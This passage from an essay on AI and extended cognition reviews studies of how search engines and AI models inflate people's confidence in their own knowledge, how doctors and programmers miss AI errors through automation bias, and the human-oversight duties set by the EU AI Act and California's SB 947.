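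Forgetting what one has saved can also be sensible. In three experiments, *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) confirmed that saving one set of material helps people learn the next. In the third, people also remembered the saved verbal material less well. According to *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* (2025), Megan Kelly and Evan Risko found that people put effort into memorising when they expected to have no external store later. But people do not always judge well when to offload. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) cites evidence that they offload more than they need to, even though offloading usually improves their immediate performance.

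Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants. They describe the average effect as moderate and statistically significant. That average means little because the studies measured very different things; one was on smartphone memory training for older people, and another was on reading comprehension tests taken on screen or on paper. Individual effects ranged from 4.38 standard deviations in the expected direction to 0.85 in the opposite direction.

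The separate estimates are more useful. The average effect on people's confidence in their own mental abilities was 0.91 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 1.59). The average effect on measures of cognitive performance was 0.56, but the interval was −0.15 to 1.28, so there may have been no effect. Gong and Yang included only published work, which tends to favour positive results. They conclude that North Americans are especially susceptible, but the negative coefficient they report for North America seems to imply a smaller effect there.

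A person who remembers the folder but not the statement seems to fit both embedded cognition and the extended mind. Supporters of embedded cognition can point out that she knows where the information is but not what it says. Supporters of the extended mind would expect the same result, because if the folder is part of her memory, her brain needs only a way to reach it, and storing the statement twice would be wasteful.

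### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on how searching the internet affects people's opinion of their own knowledge. Some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

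The searchers had also read more, which might have made them feel better informed in general. Fisher and his colleagues therefore had a comparison group read the same explanations without searching, and the difference remained. Participants also chose which of several brain images best matched how active their own brain would be while they answered. Searchers chose more active brains, which suggests that they were judging what they knew themselves rather than what they could look up on a phone.

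Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the main finding across four experiments. Participants rated their ability to explain things more highly after searching for explanations than after just reading the same ones.

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 participants. Using Google to answer general knowledge questions made people more confident in their own memory and thinking, and too optimistic about how much they would know later without the internet. Such predictions are easier to prove wrong than general ratings of ability.

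Ward also tested whether people remembered where their answers had come from. According to PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory*, participants answered 50 questions, then saw them again along with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users were less accurate than Wikipedia users, and more likely to credit their own memory for something they had found online.

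Both groups used the internet, so if access to facts alone caused the confusion, the Wikipedia users should have been just as confused. A Wikipedia user has to open an article and find the relevant line, which may leave a clearer memory of having looked. An AI assistant that answers in a single sentence is more like Google, so it might cause at least as much confusion, though Ward's experiment didn't test that.

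### Self-assessment with language models

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked how well people can judge a model's answers. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o for short trivia questions. Participants read an answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

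Participants overestimated how often the models were right, and they were worse than the models' internal confidence scores at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell which answers were correct. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, participants overestimated the models less and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better. The standard explanations had therefore left out useful information that the models contained about their own reliability.

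To match these models, Vera's imaginary faculty would have to explain its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues studied how people judge their own work with an AI assistant. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school entrance test. They scored about three points higher than an earlier group that worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points, so a typical participant might have solved 13 problems and believed she had solved 17. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

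Participants with greater technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. In tests of this kind, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when participants used ChatGPT. One possible reason is that everyone read equally fluent answers, so those who were struggling could no longer tell from a problem's difficulty that they might be getting it wrong.

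In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues tested whether people remember what they have written with an assistant's help. They divided 54 participants into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with GPT-4o, a search engine or no tool. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people who had used GPT-4o could not quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two in each of the other groups.

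Milan Stankovic and colleagues published a comment questioning the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and whether others could reproduce it. They also found inconsistencies in the reported results. A gap of 15 people against two is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups of 18. But only 18 participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used GPT-4o wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with it. Nine people in each group are too few to support firm conclusions about lasting effects on the brain.

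People can also know what an essay says without being able to quote it. Few people can quote an email they wrote an hour ago, though they know what they agreed to in it. The quotation test is good evidence that the participants hadn't composed or attended to the sentences as closely as the others had. To find out what they knew, the researchers would have needed to ask them to defend the essay's argument or apply it to a new example.

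All these models are now old, and a newer assistant might produce fewer errors for people to overlook. Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026), in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, note that few experiments have tested how AI affects memory, especially when an assistant acts without being asked. We don't yet know, for instance, whether people remember less of what they tell an assistant that keeps notes, as they do with a computer that saves files.

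### Whether the ratings are mistaken

Suppose Nadia can answer nine out of ten quiz questions with her phone and four without it. She estimates that she knows nine of the answers. A critic will say that she claims to know five answers that she doesn't. A defender of extended knowledge may reply that the phone is part of how she remembers things, so nine is correct as long as she has it with her.

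Ward sides with the critic. "We mistake the internet's knowledge for our own," he says in Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*. This assumes that the knowledge was not already people's own, which the defender disputes.

Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, makes the same assumption in mathematical form. He is interested in people who keep asking an AI system for explanations without producing or retaining much, and he proposes measuring the gap between their perceived and actual knowledge as

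G = Kᵖ − Kᵃ

where Kᵖ is how much they think they know and Kᵃ is how much they do know. In his model, Kᵃ goes up when people explain things to themselves and goes down when they let the system do the thinking for them. For Nadia, Kᵖ is nine. If we test her without the phone, Kᵃ is four and the gap is five, but if we test her with it, the gap is zero. The formula can't tell us which test to use. Adhikari chooses independent recall and the ability to apply what one has learned, which makes sense for a student who must eventually work alone. He offers the model as a guide for future experiments and has no data for it yet.

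Several of the search studies used a scale of "cognitive self-esteem", which, as Flanagin and Lew (2023) explain, has three parts: confidence in one's thinking, in one's memory, and in one's ability to find information through a memory partner. Someone who has just found ten answers on Google has good reason to rate herself higher on the last part, so we can't call a rise in her total score an illusion until we know which part went up.

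However, the defender has trouble explaining the difference between Fisher's groups. The people who read the explanations without searching could also have used the internet afterwards for the weather questions. If having access were enough for knowledge, both groups would have had the same knowledge and should have given the same ratings. The defender could say that a search engine becomes part of someone's thinking only while they are using it. That is plausible for a process such as planning a speech, but the defender would then have to give up the claim that people already know what they haven't yet looked up.

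A third possible interpretation of the ratings is that people are describing a partnership. A husband whose wife remembers all the birthdays may say "we never forget a birthday" without claiming to know the dates. Richard Heersmink and John Sutton have argued that the internet isn't a true partner, because people take information from it but never agree with it about who should remember what. Wilson and colleagues think AI assistants could come closer, since a user can tell an assistant what to keep and the assistant can remind the user later. But they think relying on an assistant that remembers without any action from the user looks less like extended memory and more like potentially harmful dependence.

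### Taking the tool away or making it faulty

Testing Nadia without her phone doesn't refute the defender of extended cognition, because a low score without a tool shows only that the person needed the tool. If surgeons briefly switched off part of Inga's brain, she would fail to recall the museum's address, but nobody would conclude that she hadn't known it that morning.

Comparing people's predictions with their scores is more revealing. Nadia may be entitled to say she knows nine answers while holding her phone, but if she expects to get nine without it and scores lower, she is wrong whichever theory is right. The table shows what each side should expect if it is right about such ratings.

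| Measurement | If people mistake access for memory | If their ratings correctly describe them with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score without the tool | Too high | Accurate |
| Predicted score with the tool | Could be accurate | Accurate |
| Rating of own knowledge after the tool is visibly taken away | Stays high | Falls at once |
| Confidence after the tool secretly becomes less accurate | Stays high | Falls, if the person can detect the errors |

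Ward's experiments provide the first measurement, and people's predictions were too high. This is the best evidence in the search studies that users are confused, because it doesn't depend on what we count as knowledge. They are confused about where the information is. A person can be wrong about that and still know the answer, just as Aristotle could remember things despite his false theory about the heart.

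Fernandes and her colleagues measured something close to the second row, since participants judged the scores they had achieved with ChatGPT's help. The defender's reply doesn't work here, because even if we treat the person and ChatGPT as a single thinker, that thinker got about 13 problems right and believed it had got 17. Having the tool available was therefore not enough to make participants' ratings correct. But people overestimate themselves without AI too, so this doesn't show that the tool was outside their minds.

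To test the last row, researchers could give people an assistant that is right 95% of the time and, halfway through, lower its accuracy to 70% on one topic without telling them. A control group would keep the accurate version. If confidence fell on that topic and not on others, users would be showing the kind of sensitivity that epistemic integration requires. Some topics should be ones on which participants have no other source of information, since people easily notice wrong answers about things they already know, such as their own street. The study could also include some people who had used the assistant for months, because philosophers who defend integration expect it to take practice and the experiments with search engines mostly lasted less than an hour.

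The same design could include a note that the person had written and accepted. Suppose participants record 20 facts about their week in an assistant's memory, and the researchers change two of them. A user like Otto, whose brain keeps no copy of what he writes down, would read out the altered notes and act on them. A user who says "that's not right" still has some of the information in her head and is using the note as a reminder. Researchers could use this test to find out how many real users resemble Otto.

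The experiments measure recall, confidence and beliefs about sources, so their results would not prove that knowledge extends into a tool. Supporters of embedded and extended cognition could accept all the results and still disagree about what the user knew while the app was closed. The measurements are more useful for judging whether a particular user meets a condition that both sides accept, such as being able to notice errors.

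### What people would say about Otto

The epistemic parity principle relies on what "we" would say without hesitation, so it matters whether people who have never studied philosophy agree with Carter about his cases. The experiments on searching didn't test this, because participants rated themselves rather than judging someone like Otto. In Ward's source test, participants had to attribute an answer to either "own knowledge" or "the internet" and could not choose both. The survey of barn cases that Carter discusses is closer in form, but it concerned perception, not stored information.

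Everyday speech gives uncertain support to extension. Clark has pointed out that people who are asked whether they know the time will say yes and then look at their watches, but "yes" may just be a polite offer to find out. The same person would hardly claim to have known that it was 4:17 before looking.

A survey could separate these meanings by giving one group a story about Otto, who relies on a notebook, and another group the same story about Inga, who relies on her memory. The notebook and the memory would be equally accurate, and Otto and Inga would behave the same way. Readers would choose between "knew the address before looking" and "knew how to find it". Other groups could read about a note the user asked an assistant to keep, a note the software inferred, or an answer the model composed on the spot.

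If most people said that Inga knew and Otto didn't, Carter could attribute their answers to bioprejudice, so the result would not refute the principle. The principle would be harder to defend if readers disagreed about a case inside the head, such as whether Vera knows the date of the Mona Lisa when it comes to mind.

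## Studies of people who check AI-assisted judgements

Epistemic integration requires that people notice when a tool stops being reliable. Researchers have used experiments, workplace records and surveys to study how well doctors, programmers and office workers notice the mistakes of the AI they use. Much of this work concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. A radiologist shows automation bias if she can see a suspicious shadow on a scan but calls the scan normal because the software labelled it normal. A patient who believes the same software does not show this bias, because he has no evidence of his own against the result.

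### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A perfect checker would keep the AI's correct answers and replace the wrong ones, so the combination would never do worse than the AI alone.

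When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

One research team compared people's accuracy with and without AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's score alone.

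In the bird task, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and the people using it were wrong only 10% of the time, so they corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or about 63%. In the hotel review task, people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will be worst at checking an assistant on subjects they know little about, which are often the ones they ask it about.

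Results differed greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. Most of the AI systems were simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and came before today's language models.

A later trial with a language model found a similar pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

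GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result may not hold for every kind of medical work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test more directly whether people notice errors by giving them wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three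 of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were about equally hard, the doctors given faulty advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the three cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Many apparently resisted the errors, although some may not have looked at the recommendation.

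The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. As Sánchez points out, it also had no untrained group. The trial shows that training didn't fully protect these doctors, but it can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Sánchez also reviews two experiments on breast screening, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one with a broader group of health professionals.

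| Participants and task | How the advice was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists put 50 mammograms into diagnostic categories | A supposed AI suggested the wrong category for 12 of the last 40 | The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones; the most experienced, 82.3% and 45.5% |
| 10 British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts | The AI failed to mark some cancers | On those cases, the median share of cancers found was 71% without AI and 39% with it |
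| 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses | Some AI recommendations were incorrect | Accuracy with incorrect advice fell significantly below accuracy without AI |

The radiologists' dramatic results don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes in hospitals. No patient depended on the answers, and the researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 30% of the rest wrong.

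The experiment with the screening readers is smaller, and it too used an unusually high number of errors. But its comparison is more useful, because the same people read the same cases without AI. They often found these cancers when they worked alone, and found fewer of them when the software marked nothing. They seem to have taken the absence of marks as a sign that nothing was there, whereas Amna, in Naeem and Hauser's story, learned to conclude nothing from her device's silence.

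People may make this kind of mistake with any source they respect. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. That fits the spirit of parity, since it gives us no reason to think machines are uniquely able to mislead people. But bad advice from a colleague usually affects fewer cases than bad advice from a system that thousands of doctors use.

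### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experiments can isolate the effect of wrong advice, but they are short, and participants know that someone is studying them. Workplace records cover what people do over several months, although other changes during those months can affect the results.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, the doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths, and they switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4%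 of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have come to depend on the software and become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. If this explanation is right, relying on a tool can weaken the skill needed to notice what the tool misses.

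But the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Over a third of the records don't give the reason for the colonoscopy. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long each examination took.

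When the software was on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues instead take these figures to suggest that doctors in earlier trials also did worse than usual on days without AI, which would have made the software look more helpful than it was. A before-and-after study isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Data from the same months at centres that never introduced the software would have helped.

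Critics have pointed out that other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that chance could explain, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first period, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's detection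 rate differed significantly between the first and third periods.

The experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, lies outside that range, but the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so practice could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies at the end.

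Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm, if real, may fade once doctors stop using the software. In that case, the Polish doctors might have relaxed because help was usually available, without any lasting loss of skill.

### Code review at a company that raised its output

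A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examined pull requests at a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, and the company kept up with the extra code by letting more of it skip human review.

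Some mistakes at this company may have gone unnoticed because no person was looking, whereas everyone in the medical experiments looked at the cases.

When people did review code written by AI, they seem to have taken it seriously. After the mandate, these pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to final acceptance, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues treat these differences as correlations because AI may have written the more complicated pull requests.

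The number of reverts, which undo earlier changes, is a rough guide to how many faults got through. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%. The code may have improved, or people may have noticed fewer of its faults, since somebody has to find a problem before they can undo it. The records don't show which happened, and they come from one company whose circumstances may have changed in other ways.

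*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular public software projects. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. People may still have checked some of the pull requests that have no recorded review, because someone can read a change and accept it without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in public AI research projects usually reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so the lower review rate may reflect the habits of a few people who submit a great deal of code.

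### What workers report about their own checking

In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for work. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking.

The survey can't establish that trust makes people careless. Someone who asks an assistant to alphabetize a list may reasonably be confident in the result and think very little about it. Carelessness could also lead to trust, because people who rarely check their assistant's work will rarely discover a reason to doubt it. To find out whether the workers were careless, researchers would have to know how often the output was wrong and how much checking each task needed.

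The workers may also have misjudged how much thinking they did. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which 16 experienced programmers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. People who are that wrong about their speed could easily be wrong about their effort. But a survey can cover hundreds of ordinary tasks that no experiment would include, so it is useful for finding what is worth studying more closely.

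### Whether better models help

People can overlook some of a tool's errors and still do better with it than without it. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI works well here partly because a radiologist can check a mark on an image quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The trial was not designed to measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

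A better model can improve results while making its user a worse checker. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old assistant gives 10 wrong answers in every 100 and its user catches half of them, so 5 get through. A newer assistant gives only 2 wrong answers in 100, but the user has grown used to correct answers and catches one error in five, so 1.6 get through on average.

If an update then brings the error rate back to 10 in 100 and she still catches one in five, she will miss 8 errors, more than she ever missed with the old assistant. She had more reason to rely on the better model but fewer errors to learn from. Its accuracy would help her satisfy the safety condition for knowledge while it lasted, but it wouldn't enable her to notice when the model stopped being accurate, which epistemic integration requires her to be able to do.

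There is some evidence that better tools make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applicants with AI. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Margondai and colleagues also cite research showing that people who monitor a system that rarely fails become less vigilant over time. Neither result involves the latest language models, but both concern human attention, which doesn't automatically improve with better software.

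Some of these results depend more than others on which AI model was used. Vaccaro and her colleagues' average depends on how good the AI was, and stronger models would probably beat people on more of the tasks. Goh's trial has the same limitation. The trial in Pakistan also used an old model, GPT-4o, but the researchers chose the errors themselves, so its result depends less on how often the model was wrong. Doctors today might trust a newer model more because it has been right more often, or they might have learned to be warier. The code review figures run to April 2026 and are the closest to present practice.

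If the AI is much better than its checker, one could also remove the checker. For the hotel reviews, that would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%. But then nobody would be able to notice if the AI got worse.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Vaccaro and her colleagues found that neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its answer made a significant difference on average, although many designers hope that these features will make people check more carefully. Expressions of doubt did help in the experiment by Steyvers and his colleagues, probably because they reflected the model's internal confidence.

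*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations of AI recommendations don't reliably prevent automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. Margondai and colleagues report a more favourable result from their own research, which combined simulations with data from 557 people who make decisions in organisations. Features that made the AI more transparent brought people's trust closer to the level the system warranted, but also made some people feel they had less autonomy.

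Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of making people stop and think, including having them wait for the answer. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others.

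Deciding before seeing the AI's answer gives users something to compare it with, which should make a disagreement easier to notice. It may also make them stick to their first idea, which is one possible explanation for the disappointing result in Goh's trial. And it does little to protect someone like Faiza, who has no idea where deep-sea creatures get their energy and would only be guessing.

People and AI could also divide a task in advance, so that each does the part they are better at. Vaccaro and her colleagues found only three experiments that tried this. On average, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the task helps.

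In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off to prevent a loss of skill. They distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts. They don't think skill reallocation is harmful in itself, provided that someone can still cope when the tool fails.

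The Polish results cast some doubt on this proposal. The centres already switched the software off on some days, and doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies without it. If AI really caused the fall in detection, this much routine work without the software did not prevent it. Deliberate practice, in which doctors find out what they missed, might work better.

Planted errors are one way to provide such feedback. Airports already do something similar, as in the story of Sissi, whose luggage scanner displayed fake weapons to keep her alert. Margondai and colleagues recommend that organisations add known errors to AI output and measure how many their staff catch, but they do not test whether this makes people better checkers. Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters did better with an imperfect AI provides some indirect support. However, many of the 27 radiologists followed wrong suggestions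 even though 30% of all the suggestions were wrong. Frequent errors may not help people who don't learn which ones they have missed.

Planted errors are at least a good way to measure checking. The pharmacist in the earlier example checks 200 prescriptions a day with an assistant that gets two wrong. When she catches one error, she can't tell whether it was the only one. If her employer adds five known errors a day for 20 working days and she catches 70 of the 100, she catches about 70% of errors of that kind, give or take 9 points. The employer would have to remove the ones she missed before they reached a patient. The planted errors would also need to resemble the assistant's real ones, because she might spot every impossible dose but overlook a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

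## What a human overseer has to know

The European Union's AI Act and a new Californian law on dismissals both describe what the person checking an AI system must be able to do, and most of that depends on what the person knows. Neither law sets a minimum for how many errors the person must catch, although an employer can measure this, for example by counting how many planted errors a pharmacist catches.

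### The AI Act's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a page by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The providers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be stronger when the risks are greater or the system is more autonomous.

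The table lists what overseers must be able to do, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and what they would need to know to do it.

| Provision | What the overseer must be able to do | What this requires knowledge of |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with faults | The system |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the risk of automation bias | The overseer's own habits |
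| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The system, such as what a risk score of 0.8 means |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide in any situation not to use the system, or to override its output | The case, because overriding needs a reason to doubt this particular output |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system or bring it safely to a halt | The system, including what happens when it stops |
| 14(5) | Confirm a remote biometric identification separately from at least one other competent person before anyone acts on it | The case |

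EU or national law can waive the last rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if it would be disproportionate there.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think using it as instructed may be dangerous.

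These duties fall on organisations rather than on the overseer personally. The provider must enable her to understand the system, and her employer must choose someone competent. She could still be unaware that last night's update had made the system worse at certain cases.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that lawmakers postponed the rules for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

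The duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it requires self-knowledge. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that providers have to enable awareness of the bias. But awareness may not change what people do. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, cites an experiment by Hwang and Jeong, who concluded that warning people about facts invented by AI was not enough to stop them accepting false information. An overseer would learn more from finding out how many errors she misses than from hearing that people in general miss them.

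### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer must not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

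The law doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that employers and employees will dispute the word in court. But once someone shows that an employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system's output or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

The reviewer needs to know about the case, but the law allows her to corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker who was late 14 times. The reviewer opens the attendance records, counts 14 late arrivals and agrees. If the clock at the worker's entrance was running 20 minutes fast, she has repeated the system's mistake. She would have caught a counting error this way, but she needed to talk to the worker or a supervisor to find out about the clock. An earlier version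 of the bill required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the law that passed doesn't include those words.

### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. For example, Marta might oversee software that approves or refuses claims for housing benefit.

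- **Causal power:** Marta can really change a decision. A button that does nothing, or an objection that her manager always ignores, doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the software is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow.
- **Self-control:** she can choose what to do and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the work.
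- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, while taking proper account of other people's interests.

On this account, the first three conditions make Marta morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions. The conditions also show a gap in Article 14(4), which covers the system's output but not its input. Marta could fully understand a refusal and still not realise that the software had read a monthly wage as a weekly one.

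Epistemic access is the hardest condition to apply. Sterz and colleagues allow Marta not to know some things as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. They leave "enough" vague on purpose, because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge. But her employer then can't tell from the definition whether she knows enough. It has to find out how well she reduces errors, and by then some claimants may already have received wrong decisions.

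The design of a job also affects what an overseer notices and does. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk that a defendant will reoffend and then pays more attention to whatever fits that prediction. They also warn that overseers who have to file a report whenever they override the system may let doubtful output stand. Marta's office could avoid this by asking her to justify a random sample of approvals as well.

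### Whether oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems

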